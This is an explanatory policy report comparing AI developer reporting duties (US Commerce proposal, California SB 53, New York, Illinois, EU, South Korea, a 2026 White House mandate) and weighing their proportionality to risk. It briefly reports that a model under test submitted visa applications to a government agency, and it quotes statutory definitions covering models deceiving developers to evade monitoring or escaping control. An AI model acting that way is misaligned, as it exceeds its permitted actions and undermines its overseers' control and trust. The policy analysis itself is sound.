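# Whether regular compliance reports by foundation model developers are proportionate to the risk of their models

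## Periodic reports and the meaning of proportionate

A periodic report is a filing that a company must submit to a public body on a fixed date, whether or not anything has happened since the last one. Banks and listed companies have filed such reports for decades. Several governments have now proposed or enacted a similar duty for the companies that build the most capable AI models, and some versions require a report every quarter. Critics argue that the reports cost more than the risk of many of these models justifies. Supporters answer that governments cannot see the risk without them. A third group wants companies to report on dangerous uses of AI instead of on the models. Much of the argument depends on the meaning of "proportionate", which is fairly exact in law.

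### Models, developers and compute

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. For example, a hospital may use the model behind a general-purpose chatbot to summarise notes, a bank may use it to write software, and a criminal may use it to draft scam emails. This range of uses makes foundation models awkward to regulate, because the developer cannot list every use in advance.

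A frontier developer is a company that trains models above a legal threshold, which lawmakers set to pick out the most capable ones. The threshold is usually measured in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and 10^26 operations is a common legal line. Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text is just over the line. Lawmakers use compute partly because developers know it before they know what the model can do. Mulani and Whittlestone pointed out in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that a company has to plan and budget for its compute when it designs a model.

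### Four ways a government can learn about a model

A periodic report is due on a fixed date. Its main advantage is that the company does not decide whether there is anything worth reporting, and a missing report is easy to notice. Its drawback is that the due date is unrelated to events.

An event-triggered report is due only when a specified event occurs, such as an incident or a new model. Stan (2026) recounts in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, told AI companies in October 2026 to report incidents. With this kind of report, the government depends on someone at the company noticing the event and deciding that it qualifies.

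A government can also ask developers for information when it needs it. Developers then do no work until they receive a request, but officials have to know enough to ask the right questions.

The remaining channel is public disclosure. In *Request for Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document* (2024), researchers at Stanford's AI institute, HAI, recommended that developers publish aggregate figures on how people use their models, much as social media platforms regularly publish figures on harmful content. They also wanted misuse incidents reported to regulators, so they saw the channels as complements. Publication lets outsiders check a company's account, but companies hold back information that might help a rival or an attacker. Mulani and Whittlestone noted that OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for withholding compute and design details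 when it released GPT-4.

Real schemes mix the channels. The "training run report" that Mulani and Whittlestone proposed would combine milestone and periodic reporting, going to the UK government before training, periodically during it, and again before and after release. It would list the chips and computing power the developer used and the results of tests for dangerous abilities such as cyberattack and weapon design. Any of the four channels can be voluntary or compulsory. The training run report would be voluntary, whereas the Biden administration used a Korean War-era law to require developers to share their safety test results (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*).

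### Prescriptive rules and rules that set a goal

A prescriptive rule specifies what a company must do, in what form and when. It might require a developer to file a set form with a dozen specified figures within 15 days of the end of each quarter. A goal-setting rule specifies the result and lets the company choose the method. It might require a developer to ensure that the regulator learns in good time of any material change in a model's risk.

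Officials can easily check compliance with a prescriptive rule and compare companies' filings. But the figures it requires may go out of date, and a company can supply them all while telling the government very little. A goal-setting rule stays relevant for longer, but it leaves a great deal to the judgment of the company and of the official who must later decide whether the company's judgment was good enough.

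The choice between setting a goal and prescribing how to meet it came up in 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute drafted voluntary guidelines with the goal that developers describe each safety test in enough detail for others to reproduce it. Stanford HAI supported the aim but thought the wording too vague to act on, because developers would read it differently and leave out things that mattered. Its researchers wanted the guidelines to name the elements to report, including the prompts, the data collection and the settings of the model under test. Their proposal pushed the goal some way towards a prescription, even though the guidelines were voluntary.

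### The AI Safety Institutes

Governments also learn about models by testing them, and several have set up AI Safety Institutes to do this. The UK opened one in November 2023. Its chair recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the responsible department had employed one AI researcher in June 2023. Within a year the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, who were testing models for skill in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, for the ability to act autonomously, and for weak safeguards. Companies gave the testers access by agreement. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers including Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations.

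The British and American institutes both changed their names in 2025. On 14 February the UK's became the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gave its focus as serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and expressly left out bias and freedom of speech. On 3 June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The U.S. Department of Commerce instructed the center to make voluntary agreements with developers and to test for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also told the center to guard against burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments. By November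 2026 the center had yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain.)

Government testing reveals more about a model than most companies would put in a written report. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently give testers versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that they can see what the model itself can do.

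Yet a government that tests by agreement is in a weaker legal position than one that receives compulsory reports, because the company can stop cooperating. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) reports that access returned after 17 days and stresses that the institute has no legal power to compel anyone. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also points out that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor disclosure of incidents. The American arrangements are voluntary too. Under an executive order of June 2026, officials use a classified benchmark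 to decide which models count as "covered". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days with a covered model before they release it to selected partners.

Tests and reports also yield different information. Mulani and Whittlestone gave three reasons access to a model cannot replace a report on it. The developer may have run tests that the government lacks the staff or skill to run. Some facts, such as how much compute went into the model, do not show up in its answers. And a developer can report while the model is still in training, when there is no finished product to test. A report cannot replace access either, because it contains only what the developer looked for and chose to write down, and a tester can look for something else.

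### The proportionality test

European courts use proportionality to decide whether a public measure goes too far. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out the test in *Fedesa* (1990), a case in which the animal-medicine industry challenged a ban on certain hormones in livestock farming. Once it is clear that the measure has a legitimate aim, the test has three steps:

1. Does the measure serve the aim?
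2. Would a lighter measure serve the aim as well?
3. Is the gain worth the burden?

Under the second step, a lighter measure rules out a heavier one only if it works comparably well, so critics must show more than that a less burdensome option exists. The court upheld the hormone ban even though the industry disputed the science, because in such fields it strikes down only measures that are manifestly inappropriate. A reporting duty could therefore survive in court even if its benefits don't justify its burden, and the policy debate is mostly about whether they do.

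American law has no single equivalent of proportionality, but two procedures serve a similar purpose. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency that wants the same information from ten or more companies or people must first get approval from the White House budget office. The agency must estimate the burden hours, meaning the staff time respondents will need, and show that the information has "practical utility". The Act defines this as the agency's actual ability to use the information, particularly to process it in a timely and useful way. The Act binds only federal agencies, so a state legislature can require reports without meeting these requirements. The other procedure is cost-benefit review. Executive Order 12866 of 1993 directed agencies to adopt a rule only after a reasoned determination that its benefits justify its costs, while recognizing that some costs and benefits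 are hard to quantify.

A simple reporting duty would require every developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to send the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities to a government body each quarter. These reports are meant to give the government early warning.

Whether the duty serves that aim depends on when the government receives the reports and whether it has staff who can interpret them. If a developer releases a model the week after a filing date, the public may have the model for about twelve weeks before the government sees the test results. Mulani and Whittlestone thought a policy manager and two technical experts could run a small pilot, which suggests that the staffing is manageable for a handful of companies.

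A lighter requirement would be a report with each new model. A developer that trains one major model a year would file once instead of four times, and the information would be fresh. But these reports could miss risks that grow after release. Stanford HAI pointed out that people sometimes discover how to get more capability out of a model only after it is in public use, and recommended that developers reassess risks periodically for that reason. This supports reporting on a schedule, though a developer could reassess every quarter and report to the government only when its assessment changed.

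Developers already run many of these tests and know how much compute they use, so the extra work lies largely in compiling, checking and legal review. The burden of reporting goes beyond staff time. Mulani and Whittlestone worried about leaks to competitors or criminals, and that a developer might run fewer tests if it had to hand over every alarming result, which would leave the government less informed than before. They suggested assurances about how officials may use the information, possibly including some protection from liability.

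### Why risk is hard to weigh

The third step requires estimating the size of the gain, which depends on the size of the risk. Risk is usually defined as likelihood multiplied by severity. Suppose that criminals use a model to commit 1,000 frauds a year, each costing $10,000. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If the same model also has a one in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs $100 billion, the expected loss from disasters is also $10 million a year. An official can count the frauds and correct the first estimate the next year, but can't correct the second this way because almost every year passes without a disaster.

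A record free of catastrophes is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly chance of catastrophe were as high as one in ten, ten years without one would still happen about a third of the time. To rule out a yearly chance of one in 1,000 with the usual 95% confidence, a government would need roughly 3,000 years without a catastrophe, all with the same technology, but AI developers replace their models every few months. The government is left with expert judgment, and *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for the UK Parliament, records continuing disagreement among experts over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

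The disagreement directly affects whether the reports are proportionate. Suppose, using invented figures, that the quarterly duty costs a developer $1 million a year and would prevent one in every hundred $100 billion disasters by prompting somebody to act in time. The yearly benefit is then the yearly chance of disaster × 1/100 × $100 billion.

| Yearly chance of disaster | Yearly benefit of the duty | Yearly cost |
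|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10 million | $1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 | $1 million |

Informed people hold views across that whole range and beyond it, so they can disagree about whether the duty is worth its cost without any of them miscalculating. Economists sometimes calculate the break-even point instead, here a yearly chance of one in 1,000, and ask only whether the true chance is likely to be above or below it. That question is easier, but the break-even point still depends on the assumption that reports prevent one disaster in a hundred. A report prevents nothing unless an official reads it and can act on it, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's release among the gaps in British law. If reports prevented one disaster in 10,000 instead, the duty in the example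 would break even only at a yearly chance of one in ten.

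## What developers must report, to whom and how often

The United States, the European Union and South Korea do not require developers to file a full report on every frontier model each quarter. The US Commerce Department came closest in 2024, with a proposal that never took effect. Legislators have since passed laws that require fairly short reports on a fixed schedule and leave most of the detail to reports that follow an event, such as a release or an accident. The schemes differ in whom they cover, how often they require reports and what a company risks by ignoring them, so an argument against one may not apply to another.

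### The 2024 proposal for quarterly reports

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect information from the developers of powerful AI models on an ongoing basis. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls and surveys of American industry, began with a compulsory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed making the reports quarterly (Federal Register, 2024).

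A company would have to report if it trained an AI model using more than 10^26 operations. It would also have to report if it built or acquired a large computing cluster, meaning a set of linked machines with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and connections faster than 300 gigabits per second. At full speed, a cluster at that limit would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real training runs operate at perhaps a third to a half of that speed, so a month is more realistic. The cluster rule would therefore cover any company that could train a frontier model within weeks, even if it only rented its machines to others.

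The proposal also required companies to count the basic step in AI training, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third, as two operations. Otherwise, a company could halve its total by counting each step as one operation and stay below the threshold.

Each company would have to email a notification by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, listing the training runs and clusters it planned for the following six months. Because consecutive notifications would overlap by three months, a training run planned well in advance would normally appear in two of them before it began.

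The notification itself could be short, but the bureau would reply with questions. These would cover:

- the company's training activities, and how it protected them against intruders;
- who owned and held the model weights, the learned numbers that anyone needs in order to run a copy of the model;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done about them;
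- anything else that bore on safety, reliability or national security.

The company would have 30 calendar days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and seven days to answer any clarifying questions. Only the seven-day deadline could be extended. If a company sent its notification on 15 April and received the bureau's questions on 1 May, its answers would be due on 31 May. If the bureau found them incomplete on 10 June, the company would have until 24 June to correct them, and a clarifying question on 1 July would need an answer by 8 July. The next notification would be due on 15 July. A company could therefore be occupied with the process for a whole quarter, but if its first answers were complete and raised no further questions, it would only have to send an email and answer one set of questions.

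A company that stopped training would have to confirm by email, for each of the next seven quarters, that it had nothing to report. If it last reported activity in April 2025, it would send its final confirmation in January 2027. These emails would take very little effort, and they would let the bureau distinguish a company that had stopped training from one that had forgotten to file.

The bureau relied on the Korean War-era Defense Production Act, so it had to justify the reports by the needs of national defence. It wanted to know whether military suppliers could obtain and depend on these models, whether attackers could disable or steal them, and whether adversaries could use them to develop weapons. To assess the weapons risk, it sought test results on biological weapons, software hacking, the manipulation of events and a model's ability to copy itself. This aim is legitimate but narrower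 than protecting the public from AI in general. Wilfully withholding required information is a crime under the Act, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both.

The bureau expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them well resourced, and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. It planned to ask its questions under an approval it already held for industrial surveys, so the White House budget office would not have separately examined the practical utility of the AI reports. The bureau invited comments on whether reports should be quarterly. It argued that a regular timetable would give the government timely information and help companies plan.

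Comments on the proposal closed on 11 October 2024, and President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The bureau never issued a final rule, so no company ever owed a notification under the proposal. It is still useful as the most detailed American design for periodic reporting on AI, and as an example of a highly prescriptive one.

### California's SB 53

California's legislature took up frontier AI regulation after the federal government stopped pursuing it, and passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The law's effective date is 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). SB 53 is less demanding than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by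 the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and that none of the newer state bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes this requirement.

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers.

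Those duties concern catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition only covers harm that a model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. It excludes ordinary fraud committed with a chatbot's help, no matter how common such fraud becomes.

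Developers must make much of this information public. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report contains little beyond contact details, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

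The only periodic filing to the state covers internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own models inside the company. Every three months, a large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. California probably singles out internal use because a company may use a model for months to write code or run experiments before releasing it, and a report tied to the release would come too late to warn anyone about that period.

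The three-month interval is only a default. A developer may follow "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing, and the statute does not require the office to agree. The office's page on the reporting portal, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, quotes this clause but does not explain what counts as reasonable. The statute requires a summary of "any assessment", but the developer's own framework largely determines how often it makes assessments and what they examine. A developer that assessed internal use once a year could plausibly argue that it had only one summary a year to send.

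California's quarterly report is therefore much closer to a goal-setting rule than the Commerce Department's proposal was. That makes it easy to comply with, but an official will find it hard to tell whether a thin summary reflects a low risk or a cursory assessment. The statute requires the office to review reports of critical safety incidents but does not require it to review the internal-use summaries. Outsiders cannot review the summaries in its place, because they are exempt from California's public records law.

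Developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The statute counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
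- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

This list is narrower than its name suggests. SB 53 would not require a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody was harmed. Supporters of periodic reports can fairly cite this gap, since many events that would warn a government of trouble do not trigger an incident report. The gap is also an argument for widening the definition of a reportable incident instead.

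The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, according to *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), a comparison by the accounting firm KPMG. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised information on the incidents it has reviewed. The state's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether the definitions, including the compute threshold, still identify developers at the frontier.

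### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally stricter than California's law, but the final version closely resembles it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The Act is not yet in force. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the codified text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

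The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's thresholds and its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. It also requires large developers to send a summary of internal-use risk assessments every three months, unless the state agrees to a developer's request for a different schedule. This gives New York a say over how often developers report, which California left to the developers.

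New York will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has, so a developer can't gain time by delaying its determination. In both states, developers must report incidents that threaten imminent death or serious injury within 24 hours.

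Reports will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The office can make rules, so it could later specify what a summary must contain. It may pass the summaries to other government bodies, whereas SB 53 expressly allows California's officials to pass on only incident reports and whistleblower reports. Large developers will pay for the office in proportionate shares.

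New York requires a second periodic filing, a disclosure statement that a large developer must renew every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owners. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and three people officials can contact. This information helps the office reach the developer but doesn't show how dangerous a model is. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement.

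The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report critical safety incidents, but it faces no civil penalty under that clause if it doesn't. This could matter for a well-funded start-up, which might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training before it earns $500 million in a year.

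Illinois followed in mid-2026. According to KPMG, its AI Safety Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, requires the same quarterly summaries of internal-use assessments, and has New York's deadlines and maximum penalties. Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it is complying with the law's requirements for its safety framework, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years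 afterwards.

An audit of this kind addresses a weakness of self-reporting because someone other than the developer checks the account. But the auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its framework, and a company can fully comply with a weak one. Legislators elsewhere have been reluctant to require even this much. According to CSIS, New York dropped a third-party review requirement from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it.

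Once all three laws apply, a large developer on the default schedule will send twelve internal-use summaries a year to three states. The shared definitions should let it send much the same document to each. Each state also lets a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. California and New York treat a breach of the chosen federal standard as a breach of state law, and New York still requires a copy of each incident report. In those two states, the substitution covers only incident reporting, so developers would still have to send quarterly summaries even if the federal government created its own reporting system.

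### The European Union and South Korea

The EU's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model, roughly its term for a foundation model, poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can designate smaller models too. CSIS concluded that the EU regime also covers more kinds of risk and harm than any current US state law, including large-scale manipulation, rights violations and environmental damage.

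A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may then argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it. The American state laws have no such way to correct for a poor threshold. A developer whose model is still classed as posing systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also keep technical documents up to date and hand them over on request.

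The timetable for regular reports on a model comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, not from the Act itself. The Commission published the Code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate its compliance by other means.

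Signatories with systemic-risk models give the AI Office a model report by the time they put a model on the market. The report describes the model, explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, and sets out the tests and safeguards behind that judgment. The developer must update the report whenever it has reason to think the justification no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must provide an update at least every six months unless nothing relevant has changed, it is about to release a more capable model within a month, or the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. The developer also reviews its general safety framework at least every 12 months.

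The six-monthly update is the closest existing equivalent to the general periodic report that critics and supporters argue about. It comes half as often as the American summaries, but it is far more detailed and covers a model that the public is using. The exceptions are important for proportionality because they spare a developer from describing an unchanged model again. They depend on the developer's own judgment that nothing relevant has changed.

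The Code's deadlines for incident reports depend on the type of harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach, so a developer would have to tell Brussels within five days about the theft that it could leave unreported under SB 53.

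These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

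South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is much milder. Its safety duties apply to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and meet further criteria in the government's decree. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act doesn't set how often developers must submit results and leaves the details to a ministerial notice. A developer can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for disobeying an order to correct a breach of these duties, but not for the breach itself. The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

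### The White House mandate of October 2026

For most of 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration opposed reporting duties for developers. It reversed its position on 9 October 2026, after Anthropic told officials that a model under test had submitted visa applications to the State Department. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported the story for Axios, in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, and published the full statement from the leaders of the president's Super Intelligence Force. The leaders wrote that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that the process was "not optional".

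The duty is broader than any in the state laws. It applies to all AI companies, whatever their revenue or computing power, and to incidents of any severity. The visa applications, for example, injured nobody and would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California. The duty is also far vaguer. The statement does not define an incident, prescribe a form or set a deadline other than "immediately". As Curi and colleagues pointed out, it also does not say how the government would enforce the duty or what penalty a company would face for failing to report.

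The statement's legal force is doubtful because it cites no statute, only a memorandum of understanding between the government and leading developers. Stan notes that Trump has called this memorandum "morally binding". A company that ignored the statement would still be taking a risk, because the government could punish it without a reporting law, using powers such as export controls. CSIS recounts that in June 2026 the government used an export control directive to block people who are not US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

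At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The task force discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan. The meeting started a 120-day period for settling the government's approach to AI, which ends on 12 February 2027. The day after the meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). On 12 November, Michael told the task force about progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, 2026).

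States could give those standards legal force. If California designated them as equivalent to its own rules, a large developer that chose to follow them would face California's penalties for failing to meet them. California could designate them only if they were at least roughly as strict as SB 53, and a purely voluntary document might not qualify.

The administration has also moved to reduce the legal risk of voluntary reporting, mainly for companies that are victims of attacks. The task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that report cybersecurity weaknesses and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026). A memo of 7 December then told agencies to spend the next 12 months encouraging such reports and to propose ways to reduce the liability that can result from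 them. Companies would still be responsible for fixing the weaknesses they report, according to Stan's *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (2026).

It is unclear whether a developer could claim this protection after reporting an intrusion by its own model, because the memo covers incidents that a company is not legally required to disclose. A developer could argue that the October statement did not legally require disclosure, but the task force would then have to accept that its mandate was voluntary.

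### Federal bills and the future of the state laws

Congress has not passed a reporting law for frontier developers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to give the Energy Department information on request or face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. It relies on officials' requests and testing rather than scheduled reports. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that in October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, and that on the same day a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Any bill that this Congress does not pass will lapse in early January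 2027.

A federal law could also remove state duties. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override them. In August 2026 KPMG said it was still unclear whether the administration would challenge the California, New York or Illinois laws, so for now developers have to plan for all three.

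### The duties side by side

The table lists the main reports that each scheme would require or does require. "Large" developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Scheme | Recipient | Trigger | Frequency | Content | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department proposal, 2024 (never in force) | Bureau of Industry and Security | Training run above 10^26 operations, or cluster above 10^20 operations per second | Quarterly, with answers to questions in 30 days | Plans for the next six months; security, ownership of weights, test results | $10,000 fine and a year in prison for wilful failure |
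| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Office of Emergency Services; the public | Model above 10^26 operations; large developers for internal-use summaries | Summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule; incidents in 15 days or 24 hours; public report with each release | Internal-use risk assessments; critical safety incidents; model details and, for large developers, risk assessments | $1 million per violation |
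| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Office in the Department of Financial Services; the public | As in California | Summaries every three months or on an agreed schedule; incidents in 72 or 24 hours; disclosure statement every two years; public report with each release | As in California, plus ownership and contacts | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois, AI Safety Act (enacted 2026) | Emergency management agency; attorney general; the public | As in California | Summaries every three months; incidents in 72 or 24 hours; yearly audit from 2028; public report with each release | As in California, plus audit findings | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
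| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (enforceable since August 2026) | AI Office | Model above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Notice in two weeks; under the Code, a model report at release, updates at least every six months with exceptions, and incidents in 2 to 15 days | Risk assessment, tests and safeguards; serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
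| South Korea, AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | Ministry of Science and ICT | System of at least 10^26 operations that meets further criteria | No interval in the Act | Results of risk management and incident monitoring | 30 million won, for disobeying a corrective order |
| White House statement, October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force; those affected; the public | Any incident involving an AI company's model | Immediately | Not specified | None stated |

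## The case that fixed periodic reports exceed the risk

Much of the criticism of periodic reports on AI dates from October 2024, when trade associations and think tanks commented on the Commerce Department's proposal for quarterly notifications. The argument behind their comments runs roughly as follows:

1. Models above a single threshold differ widely in the risk they pose.
2. A fixed schedule requires the same reports, equally often, for all of them.
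3. A report is worth its burden only if it concerns a risk large enough to justify that burden.
4. Therefore, some of the required reports impose a burden that no risk justifies.

The conclusion is modest, because a reporting scheme can be worthwhile as a whole even if some of its reports are not. In the earlier invented example, reporting costs each developer $1 million a year and prevents one in every hundred $100 billion disasters. Suppose the duty covers two developers, one whose model has a one in 200 chance of causing such a disaster each year and one whose model has a one in 100,000 chance. The first developer's reports bring an expected benefit of $5 million a year, and the second's bring $10,000. Together the developers spend $2 million for a benefit of about $5 million, so the duty would pass a cost-benefit review. But exempting the second developer would save $1 million and lose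 only $10,000 in expected benefit. Under the European proportionality test, the availability of a lighter measure such as this exemption can make a uniform duty excessive.

If officials can learn which developer is safer only from the reports, they can't exempt that developer in advance, although they could ask it to report less after its first report.

### What the critics asked for in 2024

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2024), asked for reports every six months or every year, and for 60 days instead of 30 to answer the bureau's follow-up questions. It also wanted companies to be able to affirm that a previously reported model or cluster was still operating, without describing it again, if nothing had changed.

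The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) recommended yearly reports. It said each report would need contributions from the teams that run the computing infrastructure, the teams that build and test models, the business staff who forecast customers' demand for computing, and the lawyers who support them. Both associations also thought the bureau had underestimated the hours involved.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) also wanted six-monthly or yearly reports. It warned that the quarterly schedule could be especially burdensome for start-ups, including those that serve national security agencies. This problem was hypothetical in 2024, when the bureau expected at most 15 companies to report, all of them well resourced. But the bureau predicted in its Federal Register notice that the number would grow as the technology advanced, so whether start-ups had to report would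 have depended on how quickly it raised the thresholds.

In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation objected to using computing power as the trigger for reporting, because some models that take a lot of computing to train could pose little threat while others that take less could be far more dangerous. It wanted thresholds based on performance, which officials would adjust as AI advanced. It did not ask for a longer interval between reports, and it agreed that data on the AI industry would help the government understand the country's capabilities and vulnerabilities. A performance-based trigger would release some developers from reporting and bring in others, so it would not necessarily reduce the number of reports.

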